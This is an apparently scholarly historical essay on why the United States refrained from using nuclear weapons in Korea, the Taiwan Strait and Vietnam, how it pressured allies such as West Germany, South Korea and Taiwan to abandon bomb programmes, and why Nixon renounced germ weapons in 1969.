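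Truman had his own reasons for not using nuclear weapons. When his advisers considered destroying a large dam on the Yalu River, the air force chief dropped the biggest conventional bomb in the arsenal on it and barely marked the surface. He reported that only a nuclear weapon would work, and Truman refused to use one. Truman later recalled that he "could not bring myself to order the slaughter of 25,000,000" people in China. Dean Rusk, then an assistant secretary of state, said that Truman never spent an instant thinking about using one.

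Rusk's memory was too generous to Truman. Truman's advisers discussed atomic weapons on and off for a year, and in April 1951 General Matthew Ridgway, MacArthur's successor, received authority for an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea. Ridgway later called nuclear use "the ultimate in immorality" except in retaliation or to save the homeland. Truman was strongly reluctant to use atomic weapons, but whether he would keep holding back depended on what the enemy did.

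Tannenwald also questions whether the lack of targets was as objective as it looked, since officers usually found targets if they wanted to use the bomb and none if they opposed it. In March 1951 a Johns Hopkins University research group told MacArthur that there were many large targets but that almost no troops had trained for battlefield atomic warfare. Trial runs that autumn confirmed how hard it was to find enemy formations in time. She attributes this unreadiness partly to Truman's unwillingness to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon, much as Price argues that the norm against gas left armies unprepared to use it. That is plausible, but battlefield atomic weapons were barely available in 1950, and armies are usually slow to learn to use new weapons.

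### Eisenhower and the "false distinction"

By 1953 scarcity was no longer a good reason to hold back. The stockpile had nearly quadrupled, battlefield nuclear weapons were available, and the new president, Eisenhower, wanted to end a stalemated war cheaply. The National Security Council, where the president met his senior advisers on foreign and military policy, discussed using nuclear weapons in Korea seven times that spring. Eisenhower suggested the Kaesong area as a target and argued, against sceptical military advisers, that atomic bombs were more cost-effective than conventional ones. He called atomic bombs "simply another weapon in our arsenal".

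Eisenhower and his secretary of state, Dulles, complained that other people did not see it this way. In February Dulles referred to "this moral problem" and blamed Soviet propaganda for setting atomic weapons apart. He wanted to "break down this false distinction". On 31 March Eisenhower agreed that the "tabu" had to be destroyed. Dulles admitted at the same meeting that, given world opinion, the United States could not use an atomic bomb, a remark that stayed secret until 1996. In August Admiral Arthur Radford, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained that the country was spending vast sums on weapons it was holding back out of concern for public opinion.

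Like Dulles's complaint of October 1953, these private remarks are strong evidence for the norm explanation. Some historians think Eisenhower, who could be devious, talked tough to strengthen deterrence. Tannenwald replies that he was speaking to his own advisers, not the enemy. That answers the claim that he was bluffing China, but he also had reason to persuade his own officials that nuclear weapons were usable, because he hoped to save money by relying on them.

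The same records are evidence against a full taboo. The Joint Chiefs doubted the value of atomic weapons inside Korea but thought their use outside it would be "highly advantageous". On 20 May the council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China if the peace talks failed. General Collins, the army chief of staff, explained that mustard gas would first drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions, and atomic weapons would then kill them in the open. Carrying out the plan would have broken the taboos on both gas and the bomb. China accepted terms within weeks, and the two sides signed a truce in July.

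Nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan. In his memoirs he said he was ready to use atomic weapons and would not have let any "world-wide gentleman's agreement" limit him. Tannenwald accepts that China's decision to settle explains much of why the bomb was not used in 1953. She claims only that the norm against nuclear use discouraged a casual resort to the bomb, which gave the talks time to succeed.

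### The Taiwan Strait

In September 1954 Communist China began shelling Quemoy, a small island just off its coast held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. Radford and most of the Joint Chiefs were willing to defend the offshore islands even if that meant attacking the mainland. Ridgway, by then army chief of staff, dissented, and Eisenhower warned that the result could be a world war. But in March 1955 Dulles told Eisenhower that holding the islands would require atomic weapons, and the two men began preparing the public for their possible use. Eisenhower's remark about using a nuclear weapon as one would use a bullet was part of that effort. China offered talks in April, and the shelling died down before he had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

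The shelling resumed in August 1958. The Joint Chiefs planned small nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields if China tried to take the islands, and their chairman, General Nathan Twining, accepted that the Soviet Union might reply with nuclear attacks on Taiwan. Paul Nitze, who had directed policy planning at the State Department under Truman, called the idea "asinine". Eisenhower backed away from the plan, according to Pauly. He insisted that American forces begin with conventional weapons and kept the nuclear decision for himself. American warships then escorted supply ships towards the islands, and China eased its bombardment in October.

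A less drastic method had worked, and escalation was a serious danger, so calculation largely explains American restraint in 1958. Eisenhower also knew his policy was unpopular, remarking to Dulles that year that perhaps two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed relying on nuclear weapons in local as well as global wars. Dulles saw the taboo as an unwelcome constraint in both Taiwan crises and in 1954, when the French were losing at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. China did not push far enough in any of these crises to show how much opposition Eisenhower would have accepted to break the taboo.

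### Vietnam under Kennedy and Johnson

Vietnam comes closer to a test because the United States accepted defeat without using its nuclear weapons, although it had plenty of warheads. Bundy, the national security adviser, thought small nuclear weapons might have killed fewer people than the war did. He also said that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had played very little part in the decision not to use them.

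The armed services were more willing than the civilians to use nuclear weapons. In March 1964 the Joint Chiefs advised that nuclear attacks would have a far better chance of stopping a Chinese invasion than conventional ones. They wrote in another paper that possible use of nuclear weapons "is of course why we spend billions to have them". They also thought China was less likely to enter the war than their civilian superiors did. McNamara, the defence secretary, was appalled by how lightly they treated that risk.

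Civilian officials' objections combined all the motives. In February 1965 George Ball, the acting secretary of state, warned President Johnson that using nuclear weapons against China would probably create irresistible pressure for major Soviet involvement. In the same sentence he warned of the charge that America would use such weapons only against "non-whites". Rusk, now secretary of state, objected to fallout, political costs and above all the killing of civilians. McNamara says he privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and that they agreed, although official policy in Europe depended on threatening to do so. Rusk made one possible exception, for a massive Soviet conventional attack on Western Europe, so even his moral objection depended on the stakes.

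In 1966 four members of JASON, a group of academic scientists who advised the US government on defence, studied for the Pentagon whether using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam would make military sense. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, the secret report by Freeman Dyson, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, concluded that the weapons would bring no decisive advantage even if only the United States used them. Enemy troops moved in small groups under forest cover and offered few targets worth a warhead. American forces relied on large, fixed bases, so they would lose far more than they gained if the Soviet Union or China gave the other side nuclear weapons to retaliate. The four scientists also worried that using the weapons would set a precedent for guerrilla wars elsewhere.

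The report strongly supports calculation as the explanation, but like the paper Churchill's staff wrote on gas, it deliberately leaves out ethics. Dyson later explained that he and his colleagues had taken up the subject because casual talk of using the weapons alarmed them. The report's influence on policy is unclear. If Bundy was right about his colleagues, fear of nuclear retaliation, the report's main argument, was not what mattered most to the people in charge.

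The question of using nuclear weapons came up seriously in early 1968, when North Vietnamese forces besieged American marines at Khe Sanh. President Johnson kept asking his generals to assure him that they had enough conventional forces, because he did not want to face a nuclear decision. General Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, set up a secret group to study nuclear options at the request of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He later wrote that using a few small nuclear weapons, or even threatening to, might have ended the war quickly. Officials in Washington shut the group down for fear of a leak. Rumours spread anyway, and the White House and Pentagon vehemently denied them. The generals told Johnson that they could hold Khe Sanh without nuclear weapons, and they did, so the episode does not show whether he would otherwise have used them.

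### Nixon's secret plan

President Nixon had few of these scruples. In autumn 1969 Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, and a few associates prepared Operation Duck Hook, a plan for massive bombing of North Vietnam, the mining of its harbours and possibly nuclear strikes on the passes of the Ho Chi Minh Trail. An even more secret study considered using nuclear weapons to cut the railways from China. Two scientists consulted on the targets objected on military and moral grounds. Nixon kept the plan from his secretaries of state and defence. When they found out, they urged him to drop it because of public opposition to widening the war.

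Nixon cancelled Duck Hook after huge anti-war protests in October. Tannenwald counts this as restraint imposed by other people's abhorrence of the bomb. But the protesters did not know about the nuclear option and were demonstrating against the war as a whole. They would have opposed a conventional version of Duck Hook too, so its cancellation is better evidence of war-weariness than of a nuclear norm. H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, reportedly opposed nuclear use mainly because it might cost Nixon the 1972 election.

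Nixon's account of his first review of the war, before he took office, is clearer evidence. He wrote that he rejected a knockout blow, whether by nuclear weapons or by bombing the dikes, because the uproar at home and abroad would have damaged his whole foreign policy. Even here he did not distinguish between the two. Nixon said in 1985 that he had considered using nuclear weapons four times as president, once to end the war in Vietnam, but Kissinger replied that the government had never considered it in any concrete crisis.

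### Tannenwald's taboo

Tannenwald reads these episodes as stages in the growth of one norm. In 1945 the few officials with doubts about the bomb had to argue against it, but by the 1960s an official had to justify even studying its use. Cohen, the RAND physicist, recalled that anyone in the Pentagon caught thinking seriously about nuclear weapons for Vietnam would soon be in trouble.

The norm against using nuclear weapons could restrain a leader who disliked it. Eisenhower, Dulles and Nixon treated it as a constraint that other people would enforce against them. Tannenwald calls this the norm's instrumental form. McNamara and Rusk thought nuclear use was simply wrong, so they had at least partly internalised the norm.

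She also argues that the norm made ordinary bombing look more acceptable by setting nuclear weapons apart from all others. The United States, for example, dropped the explosive equivalent of dozens of Hiroshima bombs on Vietnam.

The officers and officials who handled the bomb in the 1950s did not expect this. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) quotes Dulles on the "ultimate inevitability" of tactical nuclear weapons gaining conventional status. Radford predicted that the world would accept their use as soon as other countries had them. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) reports that Lieutenant General James Gavin, the army's research chief, told a congressional committee in 1956 and 1957 that the army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, 106,000 of them for the battlefield. He thought a single field army might use 423 in a day of intense combat. The American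 stockpile peaked at 31,255 weapons in 1967.

Tannenwald credits the anti-nuclear movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons with defeating these expectations, with some help from Soviet propaganda. The US government resisted any ban on use throughout. She concludes that the norm was not simply a product of the interests of the powerful, and points out that nuclear stalemate began to matter only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had formed. Her argument is strong against the idea that American leaders designed the norm but weaker against the idea that it suited them, because a government that relies on nuclear threats to protect its allies can oppose a legal ban and still benefit when nobody uses the weapons.

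Tannenwald's 1996 chapter with Price had already compared the bomb with gas. The first gas ban came before the weapon, whereas the norm against using nuclear weapons developed after they had been used, and without a treaty forbidding their use. In both cases, Price and Tannenwald fault deterrence theory for not explaining why one weapon should frighten or shame states more than another. In Korea and Vietnam, the United States held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons of their own, whereas in the European war of 1939–45 both sides had gas.

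### Reputation, precedent and plain prudence

In *Taboo or tradition?*, T. V. Paul accepts much of Tannenwald's history but describes a weaker restraint, a tradition that rests on reputation and that leaders can abandon. Ridgway's authority of 1951, the plan of May 1953 and Rusk's European exception all fit this account better than they fit an absolute prohibition.

Paul had himself used the word "taboo" loosely in an earlier article, *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* (1995). He counts ten significant wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states since 1945, five of them started by the non-nuclear side. In one, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which already had nuclear weapons, in October 1973. Paul argues that such attackers count on the taboo to protect them, but he also lists other reasons for their confidence, including their limited aims, pressure from the superpowers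 and the difficulty of using nuclear weapons near one's own troops. A state that wants only to recover lost territory can expect to escape a nuclear reply even if nobody has moral objections.

Realists explain non-use without the norm, by fear of uncontrollable escalation, the cost, and the danger of setting a precedent that others would follow. *Nuclear Non-use*, a student essay on the debate published by E-International Relations, attributes the argument about precedent to Sagan. For Korea and Vietnam, realists can also point to the shortage of bombs, the lack of good targets, Soviet conventional strength and the objections of allies.

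None of these factors covers the whole period. A shortage of bombs explains restraint in 1950 but not in 1953. A lack of good targets explains it in the Korean hills and the Vietnamese jungle, but not at ports, railways or Chinese airfields. The Soviet army gave Truman a reason not to waste bombs and troops in Asia, although his advisers all thought Moscow would not risk a global war then. The physicists discussed precedent in their 1966 report, but Tannenwald finds little evidence that officials worried about it during the Korean War. Realists can reply that governments often have different reasons for similar decisions, and that a twenty-year record need not have a single cause.

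### Which documents separate the accounts

| Document | What it records | How it bears on the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs' advice, late 1950 | Scarce bombs, few targets, escalation and world opinion | Fits all of them |
| National Security Council, 31 March 1953 | Dulles admits that world opinion rules out the bomb | Counts against purely military accounts; fits both a taboo and a reputation cost |
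| National Security Council, 20 May 1953 | Approval of a plan for atomic attacks on China | Counts against a full taboo at that date |
| Joint Chiefs' memo, March 1964 | Nuclear weapons would be better at stopping a Chinese attack | Counts against the baseline that they had no use |
| Ball's memo, February 1965 | Soviet involvement and the charge of racism | Fits all of them |
| JASON report, 1966 | No decisive gain, and heavy losses if the enemy replied in kind | Supports calculation; silent on morality by design |
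| White House memo, September 1967 | Nuclear strikes listed, then called "virtually unthinkable" | Favours a taboo over a weighed cost, but not decisively |

Dulles's admission is the most useful document for showing that more than military prudence restrained leaders, but it is consistent with both Tannenwald's account and Paul's. Under either account, a leader with no scruples would complain about what others would think. The accounts differ over whether leaders weighed using nuclear weapons at all, so the brief, offhand dismissals of the late 1960s are better evidence for choosing between them than the long debates of 1953.

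In September 1967 the deputy to Johnson's national security adviser listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last was to use low-yield nuclear weapons to create a wasteland in the southern part of North Vietnam, and he dismissed it in two words. In March 1968 a group of elder statesmen reviewing the war with Johnson's officials recorded that the use of atomic weapons was "unthinkable", and the record gives no sign that they had discussed it. Paul can answer that listing the option shows officials were able to consider it, and that after years of worrying about China they no longer needed to repeat their reasons. But if military disadvantages alone had ruled the option out, one would expect them to appear in at least one of the two papers.

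## Allies that gave up nuclear programmes under pressure, 1954 to 1991

Many governments that wanted nuclear weapons relied on the United States for protection, which made them easier to pressure than American presidents deciding whether to use the bomb in Korea or Vietnam. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, a history of how alliances affect the spread of nuclear weapons, finds that more than half of the states that have considered building them since 1945 were on the American side in the Cold War. Many of these states later gave up the idea.

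### How a patron restrains a client

A patron's promise of protection can reduce what a client would gain from a bomb, and its threat to withdraw protection, reactor fuel, loans or trade can increase what the client would lose by pursuing one.

A patron's promise of nuclear protection works only if its ally believes it. Baillie (2018) argues that allies judge the patron's capability, interests and resolve, and consider building their own bomb when they doubt its protection. The promise is especially hard to believe because, as Sagan points out, the patron would also fear retaliation. If an American president launched a nuclear strike in response to an attack on Bonn or Seoul, New York might be destroyed in return.

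Lanoszka thinks soldiers reassure allies more than speeches or even nuclear weapons do. An enemy who attacks the ally must also attack the patron's troops, who can slow an invasion until help arrives. Before the First World War, the French general Ferdinand Foch said France needed only one British private, and would make sure he was killed. If Lanoszka is right, an ally should start to want a bomb when the patron's troops seem about to leave. West Germany feared a land invasion and grew alarmed in the mid-1950s, when it expected American troop cuts. Japan also hosted large American forces, but it is an island and stayed calm until China tested a bomb in 1964.

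Gerzhoy argues that a patron must add threats to its promises because a client in danger can never be sure that the patron will still be there in twenty years. The threat has to come with an assurance that the patron will stay if the client gives up its programme. Lanoszka finds this paradoxical, because a client that wants a bomb for fear of abandonment should want one more when threatened with abandonment. Gerzhoy answers that the threat is conditional, so the client can keep its protection by complying. That works only if the client trusts the assurance, which is difficult when the patron has already shown that it would like to withdraw.

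Lanoszka therefore expects more from economic and technical pressure. Miller (2017) explains in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* how civil nuclear power adds to this pressure. A country with power reactors is better able to make a bomb, but outsiders are more likely to notice a weapons programme, and the country has more to lose from sanctions.

### West Germany

In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons in West Germany. *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024) describes this promise as a precondition for the country to rearm and join NATO. It did not cover production abroad. Adenauer later told President Kennedy that the promise held only while circumstances stayed the same, and that US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had accepted this reading. American officials investigated in 1962 and could not confirm that Dulles had done so.

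In 1956 press reports suggested that the United States would soon withdraw large numbers of troops from Europe. Lanoszka calls the reports unsubstantiated, but West Germany had reason to fear a withdrawal. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) describes how American governments tried and failed to bring their troops home during the first decade of the Cold War. By December 1957 West Germany had quietly joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. The only bomb project that West Germany joined ended through a French decision rather than an American threat, when de Gaulle cancelled it in June 1958, soon after he returned to power.

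American pressure on West Germany increased after Adenauer signed a treaty of friendship with de Gaulle in January 1963. The Kennedy administration, worried about a Franco-German bomb, warned that American troops might leave if West Germany sided with France against the United States. The West German parliament then added to the treaty a preamble affirming the country's ties to NATO. Gerzhoy concludes that such threats, together with assurances, made West Germany give up its nuclear ambitions.

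The assurances seem to have mattered as much as the threats. Washington had offered the Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear fleet with multinational crews, to give West Germany a limited say over nuclear weapons. When the Johnson administration dropped the plan, Bonn began to consider acquiring a bomb again, as Miller notes in his review of Gerzhoy's article.

In November 1969, a month after Willy Brandt's Social Democrats took over the government, West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Lanoszka thinks domestic politics explains the decision better than American coercion does. West Germany had also won concessions on the treaty's terms, and it went on to acquire plants for enriching uranium and for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing). Either process can supply material for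 a bomb. In 1970 the political scientist George Quester estimated that within several years West German reactors could produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year.

Gerzhoy and Lanoszka are partly explaining different things. Dependence on American troops is a good explanation of why no West German government risked a national weapons programme, but it does little to explain why the formal renunciation came in 1969, since the country had by then depended on those troops for two decades.

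### South Korea

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided, with little consultation, to withdraw about 20,000 American soldiers from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee responded with a secret nuclear weapons programme. His officials tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France and, from Canada, a type of research reactor that produces plutonium well.

India's nuclear test in May 1974 made American officials look harder at such purchases, and they discovered the programme. They warned Park that he was putting the whole relationship with the United States at risk, and held up loans for a power reactor he wanted. They also lobbied the French and Canadian suppliers. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the French plant in January 1976. Lanoszka accepts that American pressure worked here, but notes that the programme was still primitive, which made it an easy target.

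It also did not end all South Korean interest in the bomb. In 1977 President Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea, and some observers think this led to further secret work. That year a South Korean scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could solve the problem by giving his country the "nuclear umbrella" it gave Japan. The ambassador thought this made no sense, because South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. Only the troop plans had changed. The exchange supports Lanoszka's view that allies judge a guarantee by the troops that back it.

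Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal. South Korea continued to violate the inspection rules into the early 1980s, and in 2004 the government admitted that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982.

### Taiwan

Taiwan began its programme in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. It bought a Canadian research reactor similar to the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion. In November 1973 its foreign minister assured American diplomats that Taiwan would not buy a reprocessing plant, but its scientists kept building a small reprocessing laboratory of their own. International inspectors and American intelligence became suspicious, and in September 1976 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to stop. The United States sent a team of experts to check. In 1977 it told Taiwan to dismantle the laboratory or lose the American nuclear cooperation on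 which its electricity plans depended. A year later American officials suspected secret work on uranium enrichment and demanded a new promise.

The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980 to have full relations with China. It could then no longer threaten to end the alliance, which was the main threat in Gerzhoy's account. Lanoszka dates a second Taiwanese attempt to 1987 and 1988. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and an informant for the CIA, fled to the United States. The Americans demanded that Taiwan close the research reactor, and it did.

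Taiwan gave way eight years after it lost its formal guarantee. It still bought weapons and reactor fuel from the United States and sold a large share of its exports there, so the episode supports Lanoszka's view that economic and technical dependence gives a patron its best leverage. The threat of a Chinese attack to stop a Taiwanese bomb may also have played a part. That would explain why Taiwan kept the work secret, but not why it stopped so soon after the Americans found out.

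South Korea and Taiwan both promised to stop their nuclear weapons programmes, then continued where they thought Washington could not see. This is what we would expect if they were restrained by pressure from their patron, the United States, since governments that had accepted a norm against the bomb would not have needed watching.

### Clients that built the bomb

Four governments with American ties went ahead.

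| State | American pressure | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, first test 1952 | Congress ended wartime atomic cooperation in 1946 | Britain had the scientists to continue alone, and Washington resumed cooperation in 1958 |
| France, first test 1960 | Kennedy tried to persuade France to give up its weapons | France expected American protection whatever it did |
| Israel, undeclared arsenal by the late 1960s | Kennedy demanded visits to the Dimona reactor and warned that American support was at risk | Israel hid the weapons work from the visitors, and Nixon accepted an arsenal that Israel neither tested nor announced |
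| Pakistan, first test 1998 | Sanctions in the late 1970s | The United States needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 |

The British and French cases are weak evidence against the patron explanation because the patron did not press very hard. Miller's *Stopping the Bomb*, discussed in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), shows that American governments seriously considered letting some allies have nuclear weapons. Eisenhower thought that proliferation was inevitable. Miller argues that policy hardened after the Chinese test of 1964 and again after the Indian test of 1974, because officials feared that each new nuclear state would lead others to seek the bomb.

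Andrew Coe, one of the reviewers, thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He argues that if Washington had let its allies build bombs, Moscow would have let its own allies do the same, and both superpowers would have lost influence. They therefore shared an interest in forbidding everyone. Soviet allies did show less interest in the bomb. Lanoszka counts one of seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Europe, that considered it, compared with five of fourteen American allies in NATO. Moscow controlled its allies more tightly, but most of them were also less able to build a weapon.

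France and West Germany both faced the Soviet threat and relied on American protection, but France built nuclear weapons and West Germany did not. West Germany was on the front line, hosted large American forces and had formally promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. France was less constrained in these ways. The historians Badalassi and Gloriant write that the bomb gave the French a partly illusory sense of full independence, while the lack of one deepened West Germany's sense of dependence. Prestige also mattered to France, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dependence.

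Pakistan's case shows that a patron can lose leverage over a client that has grown no stronger. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto as saying in 1974 that Pakistan would not divert vast resources to a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional arms, although his government had already started one in 1972. In the 1980s the Reagan administration supplied F-16 fighters, partly on the argument that a secure Pakistan would not need a bomb. Pakistan accepted the aircraft and continued its programme. Coe argues that such efforts failed because Pakistan expected the aid whether or not it stopped. Dalton (2026) adds that the nuclear ambitions of Israel, India and Pakistan mostly predated the international rules against proliferation.

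### What the numbers show about guarantees

*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combined a statistical analysis of a large sample with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It found that guarantees reduce protected states' inclination to seek nuclear weapons. The effect was statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation, but a significant effect can still be small.

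Other statistical results conflict. In one analysis Lanoszka cites, an alliance with a major power made a state less likely even to consider a bomb. In another, having a nuclear protector discouraged states from taking their programmes further but made little difference to whether they had one. A third study compared many proposed causes of proliferation and found only a weak correlation with alliances. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017) concludes that guarantees generally have a good record but treats Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as important exceptions.

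These studies share a problem. Patrons give their strongest guarantees to the states in most danger, which also have the most reason to want a bomb. Guarantees can therefore look like failures even if they restrained those states. In Gerzhoy's count, twelve of twenty-seven clients (44 per cent) were would-be nuclear powers, but nobody can observe what the twenty-seven would have done without protection.

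Debs and Monteiro argue that a protected state has no reason to build a bomb if its patron faces all the same serious threats and is strong enough to deal with them. Miller objects that both conditions held for West Germany, which still wanted nuclear weapons. Its only serious threat, the Soviet Union, was also America's main enemy. The United States kept hundreds of thousands of troops in West Germany, and a NATO arrangement gave West German soldiers physical access to American warheads. Gerzhoy's argument that a client always worries about the future explains this case better, but it also implies that every threatened client will be interested in a bomb, and more than half showed no known interest.

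### Sanctions that worked without being used

Since the late 1970s, American sanctions have mainly deterred dependent states from starting nuclear programmes, according to *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014), which uses a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and original data on American sanctions. Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* finds that sanctions stopped only three of 22 programmes that were already running, or about 14 per cent. This figure understates their effect because governments that expect painful sanctions never begin a programme, so sanctions mostly fall on governments that have already decided they can bear them.

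A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose ten dependent and ten independent states want a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters nine of the dependent states, and the tenth starts a programme but gives it up when sanctions begin. All ten independent states start programmes and continue them. Sanctions have stopped one of the eleven programmes, or 9 per cent, although the sanctions policy has kept half of the twenty states from getting the bomb.

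Miller measures dependence by trade with the United States, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. He dates the credible threat from the mid-1970s, when Congress passed laws that cut off aid to states seeking the technology for a bomb. He argues that South Korea and Taiwan were among the few that stopped under pressure because they had started earlier and did not expect the penalty. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states started programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have since. But Lanoszka's table lists new starts in Algeria, Romania and Syria after 1980. None of those three relied much on the United States, so they fit Miller's pattern. Taiwan's second attempt is harder for him to explain, because by 1987 it knew what Washington would do.

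The reviewers in Saunders and colleagues mostly accept Miller's finding but question how much of it American sanctions explain. The NPT came into force in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls in the mid-1970s. Before-and-after comparisons cannot easily separate the effects of the treaty, the export controls and the sanctions, which came within a few years of one another. Miller finds much the same pattern whether or not his models include NPT membership, but Matthew Fuhrmann replies that the treaty could have changed how all states behaved, including non-members, by making sanctions easier to justify. Julia Macdonald objects that Miller often infers that a government believed a threat from the fact that it complied. A government can believe a threat and defy it, or hope to keep its programme secret, as Taiwan may have done.

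### Sweden and the rival explanations

Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme without a formal security guarantee. It began research after the Second World War, and in 1957 the CIA expected it to start producing weapons around 1961, when its reactors would have made enough plutonium. The armed forces wanted battlefield weapons to use against a Soviet landing. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and their women's organisation campaigned against the bomb. The government postponed the decision for years and officially limited research to protection against nuclear attack. By the mid-1960s senior officers were losing interest because a bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

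The patron explanation still partly fits Sweden. Sweden bought nuclear technology and fuel from the United States under conditions that ruled out military use, and an official Swedish inquiry reported in 1994 that the armed forces had secretly prepared to receive Western help in a war. Swedish leaders may have thought they had protection without a treaty. But no known American threat to Sweden compares with those made to Seoul and Taipei, and the Swedish debate was mostly about cost, military value and morality.

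Sagan's three models help to sort such cases. In his security model, states build bombs against threats they cannot meet otherwise, and stop when the threat fades or an ally deals with it. His domestic politics model stresses the private interests of scientists, officers and politicians. In his norms model, having a bomb symbolises a modern and important state, or forgoing one symbolises a responsible state. He thinks each model explains some cases well and others poorly. The models also lead to conflicting advice, because the United States has to threaten to use nuclear weapons on its allies' behalf to reassure them, and that threat weakens the norm against the weapons.

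Etel Solingen's 2007 book *Nuclear Logics* argues that leaders who depend on exports and foreign investment avoid the bomb because it would frighten the investors and trading partners who keep them in power, while leaders who rely on closed economies have less to lose. This fits the general contrast between East Asia and the Middle East, but Park Chung-hee sought a bomb while building his rule on exports. He gave up the French plant when the United States threatened specific loans and the alliance, which fits Miller's account of dependence better than a general wish for open markets.

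Jacques Hymans argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that the leaders most likely to choose the bomb are those he calls oppositional nationalists. They see a foreign enemy as utterly alien and their own country as its equal or better, so they feel both fear and pride. Such leaders are rare, which would explain why few countries have the bomb. Australia, one of his cases, fits this argument. It sought nuclear weapons partly because it doubted American protection, and it cancelled the project after the Labor Party came to power in 1972, although its patron and the threats it faced had not changed.

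Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) argues that the NPT changed what governments wanted. Some became convinced that the bomb was wrong or unnecessary, and others wanted the approval of states they admired. The domestic debate in Sweden, one of her cases, fits a norm explanation well, but the treaty cannot have started the shift there, because Swedish interest in the bomb had faded before the NPT opened for signature in 1968. For states that gave up later, the effects of norms and patrons are harder to separate. Miller suggests that dependent states are also more receptive to norms that the United States sponsors, so his measure of dependence may capture some of the effect that Rublee attributes to the treaty.

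## Weapons given up by choice or by bargain, 1969 to 1996

When the United States gave up germ weapons in 1969, no ally was in a position to forbid them. It had little reason to fear germ attacks in retaliation, because its officials knew of no country that treated such weapons as important to its security. Nixon announced the decision on 25 November, a few weeks after he cancelled Duck Hook, a planned escalation of the Vietnam War. He had recently been willing to study nuclear strikes, so a general horror of mass killing probably doesn't explain the decision.

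The army had worked on germ weapons since the Second World War. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes trials in Utah in which scientists sprayed Q fever bacteria over volunteer soldiers. The stockpile included more than 200 pounds of anthrax, but the army could not have used germs on a large scale at short notice. The government's main review, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), put the programme's cost at about $36 million a year and listed eight aircraft sprayers and no missiles ready to carry germs.

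### What officials weighed

Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for the review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the chemical and biological programmes. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 nerve agent from an army test in Utah had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wanted the government to publicise any renunciation widely, to overcome a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

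The military case for germs was weak. They take days to make people ill, and nobody can reliably predict or confine their effects. The staff of the National Security Council concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". A country that answered a germ attack with germs would need time to notice the attack and strike back, and would then have to wait for the disease to develop. Retaliating with nuclear weapons would be faster. The National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), the minutes of a discussion on 30 October, records that Ronald Spiers of the State Department could imagine using germs first, almost as a strategic weapon, but thought the United States would be using nuclear weapons by then too. Kissinger asked why it would need germs in that case.

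Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep a full germ arsenal, and the uses they proposed for it impressed no one else at the meeting. Their representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, said germs would be highly effective against civilians. If a treaty sharply limited nuclear weapons, he warned, the United States might face a strong Soviet germ arsenal with nothing to match it. He also suggested using a non-lethal germ to capture an island, where the defenders would develop a high fever within two to four days and stay ill for a week or more. He acknowledged that some people, possibly children and the old, would die. A White House science official answered that there was little data to show how well germs would work even in that case.

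Kissinger also asked whether countries could acquire germ weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague who sent Kissinger studies of the subject, had already addressed this in Senate testimony, published as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. He called germ weapons useless between nuclear powers, because the victim's missiles would survive to retaliate, but said they held advantages for poor countries without the bomb. On this argument, the United States had a selfish reason to keep germ weapons disreputable, since they would let weak states threaten it cheaply. The minutes do not show officials pursuing the point, so it may have mattered less to them than the weapons' military faults.

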